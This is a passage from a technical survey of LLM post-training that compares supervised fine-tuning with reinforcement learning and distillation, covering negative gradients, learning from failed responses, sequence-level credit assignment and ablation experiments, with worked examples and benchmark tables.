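Most of the published leads evidently came from weak baselines. On the household tasks, Xie and colleagues' SFT model scored 65.7% even before tuning, compared with the published 28.8%. The remaining leads do not clearly grow with length, since the lead on short grade-school solutions is as large as the lead on a many-turn game.

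Selecting successful responses gives SFT extra information, because a program has to judge each response. In the main experiment, this selection raised recovery by 6.5 to 7 points for SFT and by at most 1.6 points for the two methods using student-written responses. SFT on unselected responses would therefore have trailed those methods because it copied the specialists' failures, rather than because it lacked practice with its own.

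One comparison in the study comes close to isolating exposure bias. In the agent tasks, a mistake in one turn changes what the model sees in the next. In a hybrid method, the student wrote each response, but the earlier turns came from the teacher's records. In full on-policy distillation, the student wrote the earlier turns too. Both methods minimised the same KL divergence. Across the four models, full on-policy distillation recovered 0.5 to 2.5 points more of the specialists' gains than the hybrid, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

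When Xie and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter specialists into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, SFT recovered more of the specialists' gains than on-policy distillation did. SFT recovered 99.3% of the gains on agent tasks and on-policy distillation 73.3%. On the mixture of tasks, the figures were 92.5% and 77.4%. On-policy distillation should have had the advantage, since a small student cannot reproduce larger teachers exactly and its mistakes could compound. But SFT caused more forgetting. After training on the agent tasks, the student lost 14.8 points on other tasks with SFT, compared with 3.3 with on-policy distillation.

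*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) also proposes to reduce exposure bias without samples from the student, by mixing the teacher's chosen tokens with its full next-token probabilities. If such methods work as intended, a model with exposure bias would not necessarily need on-policy training to overcome it.

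## Learning from bad responses

Xie and colleagues ran SFT on their specialists' successful responses and discarded the failures. RLHF keeps the failures and uses negative gradients to make them less likely. This could explain part of its lead if the model learns something from failures that it doesn't learn from good examples.

SFT has no way to mark a response as bad. Its loss is computed only on demonstrations, so a wrong answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one. Reinforcement learning from feedback lowers a wrong answer's probability directly when the answer loses a comparison or receives a below-average reward.

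### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model chooses among three answers. The network gives each answer $v$ a number $z_v$, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, $\pi_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. A training step that raises the log-probability of answer $y$ changes each logit in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-\pi_y & \text{if } v = y\\ -\pi_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

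A negative gradient lowers the logit of $y$ and raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

| Update | Correct answer | Tempting mistake | Absurd answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Raise the correct answer (SFT) | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Lower the tempting mistake | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Do both, as a comparison does | 72% | 19% | 9% |
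| Lower the absurd answer | 26% | 71% | 3% |

Lowering the probability of the tempting mistake by 16 points raises that of the correct answer by 14. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern for single tokens and conclude that a negative gradient moves probability toward alternatives that were already relatively likely under the model.

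This helps only if the next most plausible answer is right. Suppose the correct answer starts at 5%, one mistake at 60% and another at 35%. If training lowers the first mistake's probability by 18 points, 17 of them go to the second mistake. A policy that trains on fresh samples will soon produce the second mistake and learn to avoid that too, but a fixed dataset may not contain it.

The last row of the table shows a different danger. Lowering the probability of an answer that was already unlikely mostly raises the probability of the most likely one, so here the tempting mistake becomes more likely and the correct answer less likely. A policy rarely samples its own unlikely answers, but offline data can contain many responses that the policy would almost never write.

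### The same data with and without a negative gradient

In the offline half of their study, Tajwar and colleagues compared methods trained on the same fixed data. The cleanest test used their artificial problem with 10-token responses. One method was SFT on the best responses in the dataset. When the researchers added a negative gradient, a term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred responses, the policy earned a much higher reward and matched IPO, which has a negative gradient built in. Negative gradients helped less when the starting policy already favoured good responses.

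The length tasks gave similar results. DPO learned to write much shorter responses than SFT on the preferred responses did, but the two did equally well when the target length was close to the average. On more realistic data, where a gold reward model scored the policies, DPO improved much more than SFT, both with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm and with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a larger set of comparisons. These language-model comparisons are less controlled than the artificial one, because DPO also differs from SFT in using a reference policy and in how it weights pairs.

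Tajwar and colleagues then tracked how likely the preferred and rejected responses became. SFT on the preferred responses raised the probability of both, even though it never trained on the rejected ones. That cannot happen to the tempting mistake in the three-answer example, but a language model uses the same parameters for every response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the weights on raising the first and lowering the second. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities by about

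$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\,\big(c_1 \|g_w\|^2 - c_2\, g_w \!\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\,\big(c_1\, g_w \!\cdot g_l - c_2 \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

SFT sets $c_2$ to zero. If two summaries share most of their wording, their gradients point in similar directions and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, so making the good summary more likely also makes the bad one more likely. A negative gradient can prevent this, but if $c_2\, g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $c_1\|g_w\|^2$, the preferred response becomes less likely too. Tajwar and colleagues prove that when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative on average, adding a negative gradient makes preferred responses more likely, and rejected ones less likely, than SFT alone does.

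With the Mistral model, DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With the small Pythia model, it lowered both, though the rejected ones fell further, and the freed probability went to responses outside the dataset. The researchers suspect that the Mistral run went better because the model was larger and the responses in each pair were easier to tell apart, since a GPT-4 response might be paired with one from GPT-3.5. DPO still beat SFT with the Pythia model, so the responses that gained probability must have been fairly good, although the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that they will be.

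### Training only on failures

Zhu and colleagues went further and trained a model without any good responses. Their models attempted 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set, eight times each, and a program marked the answers. One version trained only on its correct attempts, to make them more likely, while another trained only on its incorrect attempts, to make them less likely. They measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@$k$), a score that varied attempts can raise when $k$ is large. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one attempt and with 256.

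| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% / 96.9% | 6.1% / 46.7% | 41.0% / 100% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% / 91.2% | 11.6% / 43.3% | 62.6% / 92.5% |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7% / 96.9% | 10.0% / 53.3% | 60.9% / 100% |
| PPO | 76.6% / 96.3% | 8.5% / 43.3% | 62.0% / 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% / 95.5% | 10.3% / 50.0% | 61.7% / 97.5% |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% / 96.7% | 10.6% / 56.7% | 62.0% / 97.5% |

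The model trained only on failures came close to PPO and GRPO with one attempt per problem and matched or beat them with 256. Some of these leads are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the model's 53.3% is one problem more than GRPO's 50.0%. The harm from training only on successes is clearer, because that model did worse than the untrained one on all three tests when both had 256 attempts.

A small example shows how this loss of variety can arise. Suppose a model gives two correct solutions to a problem a probability of 30% each and a wrong solution 40%. If the model samples the first correct solution, one training step raises that solution's probability to 55% and lowers the second's to 20%. The model is then more likely to sample the first solution again and raise its probability further. If the model instead samples the wrong solution, a step that lowers its probability raises each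 correct solution to 39%.

Training on failures also depends on the model already being able to produce a good alternative. The untrained model could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. Training on failures left that figure unchanged but increased the frequency of solutions the model could already find. The experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this reading. In its "thinking" mode for long reasoning, the model solves 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt, but the researchers trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Training on failures brought it to 94.0%, while training on successes did not improve it.

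Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models and found that performance declined when they trained on failures alone for hundreds of steps. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three starting models and got less favourable results. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that learns from both successes and failures.

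| Starting model | Correct attempts only | Incorrect attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already fine-tuned on long reasoning | Got worse | Got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Began to guess answers without reasoning | Fluctuated, and eventually wrote garbled characters |

In the first example, lowering the probability of the tempting mistake raises the absurd answer from 10% to 12%. The garbled text is an extreme case of the same effect. A real model has many thousands of irrelevant tokens at each position, and each is sampled too rarely for training to correct it quickly. Also raising the probability of some correct responses moves some of that probability to them instead. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best results on held-out problems when correct attempts had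 half the weight of incorrect ones.

### Near misses

If the probability removed from a bad response goes to the most likely alternatives, plausible mistakes should make better negative examples than absurd ones. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones. To answer a question, they chose the option with the largest difference between its log-likelihoods under the two copies.

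On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers and 81.2% with the two copies combined. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of incorrect examples from 64 to 128, which added almost 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct examples typically added less than one. A few dozen wrong answers cannot teach much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to plausible wrong answers.

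They then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer came from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a test about everyday activities. Near misses worked best. SFT on correct answers also handles these errors worst, because it raised the likelihood of correct answers without much lowering the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

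This is indirect evidence about negative gradients, because neither copy was trained with one. The second copy learned to make wrong answers more likely, and the subtraction happened only when the system chose an option. The combined system also cannot easily write text. Even unrelated answers raised the score to about 70%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from the subtraction itself, perhaps because it corrects for phrases that are likely after any question.

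Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model to write convincing wrong solutions, giving it a high reward when its final answer was incorrect but its solution followed the required format and scored well with a reward model and a language-model judge. They then used DPO to further train three models already trained with GRPO, with correct solutions as the preferred responses and these plausible failures as the rejected ones. The published averages divide the sum of seven test scores by eight, so the table gives corrected averages.

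| Training after GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with ordinary failures | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible failures | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| SFT on failures | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

Only plausible failures helped all three models, but the gains were at most 0.6 points, and another training run might erase them. The harm from ordinary failures is clearer, at least for the smallest model. Di and colleagues found that ordinary failures mostly contained faulty logic, while plausible ones mostly relied on a false fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument. A model may need little further training to avoid obvious errors, and lowering their probability could then affect good responses the way lowering the probability of the absurd answer did in the first example.

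The rejected solutions still have to be wrong for this training to help. In another test, Di and colleagues dropped that requirement and trained the original Qwen2.5-7B model on the resulting solutions. Its average mathematics score fell from 33.3 to 27.0, whereas rejected solutions that were wrong had raised it to 34.5.

### When imitating failures helps

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* that SFT on failed solutions helped a model, even though SFT makes such solutions more likely. Failures can therefore teach a model more than what to avoid. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and another on 19,000 solutions to the same problems that ended correctly.

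| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| SFT on solutions with wrong answers | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| SFT on solutions with correct answers | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Training on wrong solutions thus produced about three quarters of the improvement on AIME 2024. The first row is only a rough starting point, though, because the fine-tuning began from the base model. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and many contained valid steps, checks and corrections before the final error. A model that has never written long reasoning can learn these habits from a failed attempt.

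In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) even found that training on wrong solutions helped more than training on correct ones outside the subject of training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.5% on mathematics after SFT on either wrong or correct mathematics solutions. On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 66.2% after training on wrong solutions and 51.4% after correct ones. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of wrong solutions, which makes them harder to fit and may discourage the model from learning shortcuts.

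However, up to 71% of the mathematical solutions marked wrong may have been correct. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 in a category for problems with the evaluation itself, such as a faulty reference answer or an answer that the checking program misread. In a second experiment, with training data from the multiple-choice test MMLU, only 23% of the failures fell into this category, and wrong solutions had a smaller and less consistent advantage on other subjects.

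The benefit of imitating failures depends on what the model can already do, so these results weaken the case for negative gradients less than they seem to. In Di and colleagues' experiment, SFT on failures made all three GRPO-trained models worse. Yang and colleagues also further trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the model's own correct solutions lowered its AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, and every offline method that also learned from its incorrect solutions scored higher than SFT did. Imitating failed attempts can therefore help a model that has yet to learn to reason at length, while a model that already knows how can benefit from learning to avoid them.

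### What the label contributes

Some methods treat a response as bad without anyone having judged it. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) pairs each demonstration with the model's own response to the same prompt, and always counts the demonstration as the winner. In Theorem 2.4, Swamy and colleagues show that a version of this method with a linear loss gains nothing over SFT. For a demonstration $y_d$, the expected update is

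$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_d \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the SFT step. The second is always zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The three-answer example shows how the updates cancel. Lowering the correct answer changes its logit by −0.7, and lowering either of the other answers raises that logit by 0.3. The model samples the correct answer 30% of the time, so the average change is $0.3 \times (-0.7) + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$. Lowering every sample therefore only adds noise. For the same reason, a constant baseline leaves the expected REINFORCE update unchanged.

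A sample from the current policy is therefore useful as a negative example only if its label carries information or the loss is nonlinear. DPO's loss is nonlinear and gives more weight to a pair when the policy still favours its own sample over the demonstration, so training pushes some samples down more than others and the effects no longer cancel. A program that checks answers supplies an informative label. If training pushes down only the wrong answers in the example, the correct answer's logit rises by $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ on average.

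It also rises by 0.21 if training raises only the correct answer, since $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The chance of a correct answer is one minus the chance of a wrong one, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same goal, and the two halves of Zhu and colleagues' experiment have the same expected update for any given policy. The differences they measured must come from practical details of training, such as using only eight attempts per problem and making several updates from each batch. With unlimited samples and very small steps, a policy would learn the same thing from its failures as from its successes.

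## Scoring whole responses instead of single tokens

One explanation for reinforcement learning's lead over SFT is that it scores whole responses. This is sometimes called "sequence-level credit assignment", a phrase that mixes two ideas, the objective and credit assignment. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase. In SFT it is the likelihood of the demonstrator's tokens, and in reinforcement learning it is the quality of the finished response. Credit assignment means working out which tokens earned the score. Scoring whole responses can improve the objective, but it makes credit assignment harder because one score covers hundreds of tokens. A wrong answer, for example, usually contains good tokens as well as bad ones, and a negative gradient pushes against all of them.

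### One fatal token

Suppose a prompt contains a railway timetable and asks when the last train leaves. The demonstration reads "It leaves at ten". Model A nearly always writes "departs", so it gives "leaves" a probability of 10%, but it gives "ten" 90%. Model B gives "leaves" 90% and "ten" 10%, so it usually gives the wrong hour. If the models agree on the other two tokens, their SFT losses are identical, because each model has a loss of 2.30 on one of these tokens and 0.11 on the other. If the reward is 1 for the right hour and 0 for a wrong one, model A averages 0.9 and model B averages 0.1.

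This mismatch matters only while the model is imperfect, because a model that reproduced the demonstrator exactly would also get the demonstrator's reward. An imperfect model has to make some errors, and maximizing likelihood does not favor harmless errors over harmful ones.

The single score is worse at credit assignment. A third model is equally likely to write "ten" or "nine", whichever verb it has used. REINFORCE samples "It departs at nine", which scores 0. The average score is 0.5, so every token gets a weight of −0.5. In the table, "push" means the change in a token's logit for a step of size 1, which equals the weight times one minus the token's probability.

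| Demonstrated token | SFT loss | SFT push | Sampled token | REINFORCE push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It (90%) | 0.11 | +0.10 | It (90%) | −0.05 |
| leaves (60%) | 0.51 | +0.40 | departs (40%) | −0.30 |
| at (90%) | 0.11 | +0.10 | at (90%) | −0.05 |
| ten (50%) | 0.69 | +0.50 | nine (50%) | −0.25 |

"Departs" is harmless, but it gets a larger push than "nine", the only wrong token. Over many samples, the pushes on "departs" average zero because it appears as often in right answers as in wrong ones. "Nine" goes down by 0.25 with every sample, because raising "ten" also lowers "nine". The expected update therefore penalizes "nine" and not "departs", and the larger push on "departs" in this sample is noise.

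The noise grows with length because REINFORCE multiplies $R-b$ by a sum of gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, one for each of the response's $T$ tokens. Each term averages zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If one token determines the reward, the useful part of the update stays the same size while the variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$. A 400-token answer whose tokens are each as uncertain as those in the example would need about 100 times as many samples as the 4-token answer for an equally clear signal.

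### SFT as a policy gradient with the reward fixed at one

The two push columns come from the same formula, except that SFT takes its text from the demonstration and fixes the weight at 1, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it. The odd reward that Jiang and colleagues use, which only an exact copy of the demonstration $y^*$ earns, gives the same step from the policy's own samples:

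$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x).$$

The expectation weights each response by its probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the SFT step. The implied reward is 100 for a demonstration with a probability of 1% and 2 for one with a probability of 50%. To correct this, *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability.

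SFT also lacks a baseline. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT therefore gives every demonstration the same weight, no matter how often the model already solves the problem. If the baseline were the model's success rate, a demonstration would get a weight of 0.1 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.9 for one it solves 10% of the time.

SFT and REINFORCE both weight all the tokens in a response equally. But SFT's signal is denser because it supplies the right next token at every position, while REINFORCE provides only a single reward for the whole response the model sampled.

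If reinforcement learning does better because it scores whole responses, then selecting responses by such a score and training on them by likelihood should work about as well. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, using expert iteration with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model generated four solutions to each mathematics problem and was trained on the correct ones. Its average on three tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3%, and to 56.1% when they also corrected for samples that came from an earlier version of the model. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 56.3%. The token-by-token SFT loss was evidently not a great obstacle when the training text was selected by whether the whole answer was correct. However, the model also generated its own training text, so the gain over the starting model does not measure the effect of the objective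 alone.

### Twenty-first-century translation and its sceptics

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues argued for whole-text objectives before large language models existed. Researchers at the time trained networks to predict the next word but evaluated them on the finished text. For translations they used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference, and for summaries they often used ROUGE-2, which counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. Ranzato and colleagues trained networks using these scores as the reward.

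REINFORCE never converged from a random start, because the model had to choose each word from thousands. MIXER instead started with a model already trained to maximize likelihood. It applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each text, then to a few more at a time until it covered the whole text.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Image captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
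| Likelihood on the reference text | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Likelihood, partly continuing from the model's own words | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

The middle method addresses exposure bias but still scores one word at a time. In translation it achieved most of MIXER's gain, so the whole-text reward seems to have added little. In summarising it did worse than likelihood training, and only MIXER did better. The middle method is a poor control, though, because it trains the model to produce the reference's next word even when the model's own prefix has made that word wrong.

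Changing only the reward gives clearer evidence. On summaries, MIXER scored 9.32 on BLEU when the reward was BLEU, but 5.80 when it was ROUGE-2, another whole-text score. Likelihood training, which used no such score, reached 8.16. Both versions of MIXER sampled text and spread credit in the same way, so the difference between them came from what the reward measured.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the reward caused much of the improvement. Reinforcement learning raised their German–English system's BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73, while its distribution over words became much more concentrated. Concentration alone can improve text, as lowering the temperature sometimes does. In a simulation, even a reward of 1 for every token made the distribution slightly more concentrated after one step.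 A constant reward changes nothing on average, but a single step usually raises the probability of a token that was already likely.

They also simulated how long the best token takes to become the most probable. With an informative reward, it did so within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

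*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) ran the constant-reward test while adapting a full translation system to a new kind of text. BLEU stayed at 20.35 with a constant reward and rose to 22.62 with an informative one, so the reward mattered in this setting. Subtracting an average baseline raised BLEU further, to 24.53. The baseline adds no information about translation quality, which suggests that noise had limited the method.

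### The response as a single action

PPO is meant to reduce this noise by treating each token as an action. A second network estimates how well a partial response will turn out, and a token gets credit when it raises the estimate. But the estimates can be wrong. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF doesn't need these estimates, because the reward model scores only finished responses and the whole response can count as one action.

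They trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. All methods in the same column of the table used the same reward model. Each figure is the percentage of the model's outputs that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response.

| Method | Action | Summaries | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
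| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO with four samples per prompt | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO is REINFORCE with a better baseline, the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. The two middle rows are close, as expected, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so treating the response as one action leaves the expected update essentially unchanged. Most of PPO's deficit remains when it is compared with the other token-level method, which suggests that the second network's estimates are responsible. In a separate test, PPO's reward fell steadily as it relied more on those estimates. The gap on Llama conversations probably also reflects a bad training run, since PPO's answers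 there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE.

These results are evidence against estimating each token's credit from a final score. They don't show that real feedback on tokens would be useless, because none of the methods received any.

Ahmadian and colleagues think noise matters less in RLHF than in older work because training starts from a strong model, which usually considers only a few next tokens plausible. A choice between two tokens adds variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one token has a 99% probability, so 400 choices at 99% add about as much variance as 16 at even odds. Reasoning traces are much longer, but Wang, Li and colleagues, in *SPPO*, also favour a sequence-level version of PPO for them, arguing that token-level credit becomes unstable over long chains.

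### What GSPO moves to the sequence level

In 2025 the Qwen team introduced group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), whose name suggests that it replaces token-level rewards. It doesn't, because GRPO already gives every token the same credit. The two differ in their importance weights, which correct for making several updates from one batch by comparing the text's probability under the new and old policies. GRPO calculates one for each token, and GSPO calculates one for the whole response:

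$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

If one token in a 100-token response has become twice as likely and the others haven't changed, GRPO doubles that token's weight, while GSPO multiplies all 100 weights by 1.007. Both methods also clip, which means they stop updating on text whose weight has already moved too far.

The Qwen team reports that GSPO gets better results than GRPO with the same training compute on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Such a model processes each token with only a few of its parts, called experts. An update can change which experts process a token, which makes the probabilities of single tokens unstable. GSPO converged without the workaround that GRPO needed, which was to replay the old choice of experts.

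GSPO's weights may not be the reason for its success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from a close variant of GSPO but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without them mostly overlapped. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO doesn't distinguish between segments of a reasoning trace. In either case, GSPO and the method it was compared with used the same reward, so GSPO's success is evidence about how to reuse old samples.

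### Finer credit for the same goal

If giving every token the same credit is a serious handicap, assigning credit more finely should help when the goal stays the same. Singh, Chen and colleagues (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in success rate between its start and its end. In the timetable example, continuations of "It departs at" would be right half the time and continuations of "It departs at nine" never, so this method would assign all the blame to "nine".

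With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, assigning credit to each segment of a response scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the extra continuations used to estimate that credit made up 91% of the text the model generated. For the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. For the same training time, GRPO led by 7.8 points, or by 2.2 when the segment method used one continuation per cut. A learned estimate of each segment's credit, which needs no continuations, did about as well as GRPO for the same number of tokens but slightly worse for the same training time.

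Better credit assignment thus made each update slightly more useful, but making many coarse updates helped more than making a few precise ones. The main experiments used short solutions, limited to 380 tokens. When Singh and colleagues raised the limit to 768, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points, which is weak evidence that finer credit may become more useful as responses get longer.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, separately varied the score and how credit was spread. Their agent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, handled retail customers' requests by calling software tools, and a program checked the final state of the shop's database. For each random seed, every version trained on the same batch of attempts. The last column shows a graded measure of success on held-out tasks.

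| Score for an attempt | How the credit was spread | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.522 |
| All or nothing | Evenly over all turns | 0.484 |
| Partial credit | Evenly over all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial credit | On turns where the database showed progress | 0.510 |
| Partial credit | On random turns | 0.513 |

Changing the score from all-or-nothing to partial credit raised the result by 0.079. Concentrating the same credit on a few turns lowered the result by about 0.05, whether the turns were well chosen or random. Success required five to eight tool calls in sequence, but in 98% of attempts visible progress came in a single turn, the final change to the database. Credit for visible progress therefore missed the steps that looked up the customer and the order. These figures come from one round of training and at most five seeds, but the drop from concentrating credit reappeared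 over 32 seeds with an agent based on Llama.

Together with the MIXER results, this indicates that whole-response scoring helps because of what the score measures. Giving every token the same credit is a drawback of the method, but attempts to avoid it have so far had larger drawbacks or left out steps that mattered.

Partial credit can also damage the objective. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a model to pick the database columns needed for a query. An exact-match reward improved its choices by 2.7 points and partial credit by 0.8, possibly because partial credit rewarded plausible but incomplete selections. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), which trained models to put a document's parts back in order, found that exact match did much worse than partial credit with a Qwen model and about equally well with a Llama model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training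 of Language Models* (2026) points out that under exact match, a policy that never samples the target gets no reward to learn from.

### Where each kind of feedback works best

Feedback on single tokens can also come from another model, as in on-policy distillation. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) asked which model should train on a limited supply of problems with checkable answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve or its 8-billion-parameter teacher.

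| Training of the small model | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on its own answers | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Token-level feedback from the original teacher | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Token-level feedback from the teacher after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% |

In both distillation rows, the small model first imitated the teacher's next-token probabilities on the teacher's solutions, then received the teacher's feedback on every token of its own solutions. The feedback was equally dense in both rows, and the results differed because only one teacher had been trained with whole-answer rewards. Dense feedback from the teacher without that training worked less well than a single score per answer. The methods ranked in the same order with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The comparison controls for the supply of problems but not for computation, and running GRPO on a larger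 teacher takes more computation.

Whole-response rewards became useful to the small model again after distillation. After Sang and colleagues used half the problems for distillation, the model scored 75.4% on MATH. GRPO on the other half raised this to 78.5%, while further training on the first half raised it only to 75.7%. They conclude that whole-response rewards work best on a model that can already find good answers, and that token-level feedback works best for passing those answers on to a smaller model.

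Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, combine feedback on whole responses and on single tokens in one model. A copy of the model that sees the reference answer or solution gives feedback on each token, but only in responses that the checking program has scored above the group's average. They warn that without this restriction, the copy could reinforce plausible tokens in a solution that is wrong as a whole.

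## Experiments that remove one ingredient at a time

GRPO samples responses from the current policy, evaluates them, gives each one a single score, and lowers the probability of the bad ones. SFT on demonstrations does none of these things, so comparing the two methods cannot show which ingredient matters. Several simpler methods have only some of these ingredients, so comparing them with full reinforcement learning is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs.

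Best-of-n sampling removes the reinforcement learning step. The model generates $n$ responses, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Any gain comes from choosing among responses the model could already generate, and generating each answer takes $n$ times as much compute.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains that gain into the policy. The developer samples one batch of responses from a fixed model, keeps the best or correct ones and runs SFT on them. Expert iteration repeats this, sampling each round from the latest policy. Both methods discard the failures, so they have no negative gradient.

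Best-of-n distillation is any method that trains a policy to match the results of best-of-n sampling with a single sample. SFT on the winning responses is one such method. Others also lower the probability of the losing responses, which makes them a form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Judgements | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Whole-response scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No | No |
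| SFT on preferred responses | Yes | No | No | Only to select text |
| DPO on fixed comparisons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-n | Yes | From the starting model, without training | No | Only to select an answer |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yes | Once, at the start | No | Only to select text |
| Expert iteration | Yes | Once per round | No | Only to select text |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher's, on each token | Yes | Yes | No |
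| REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

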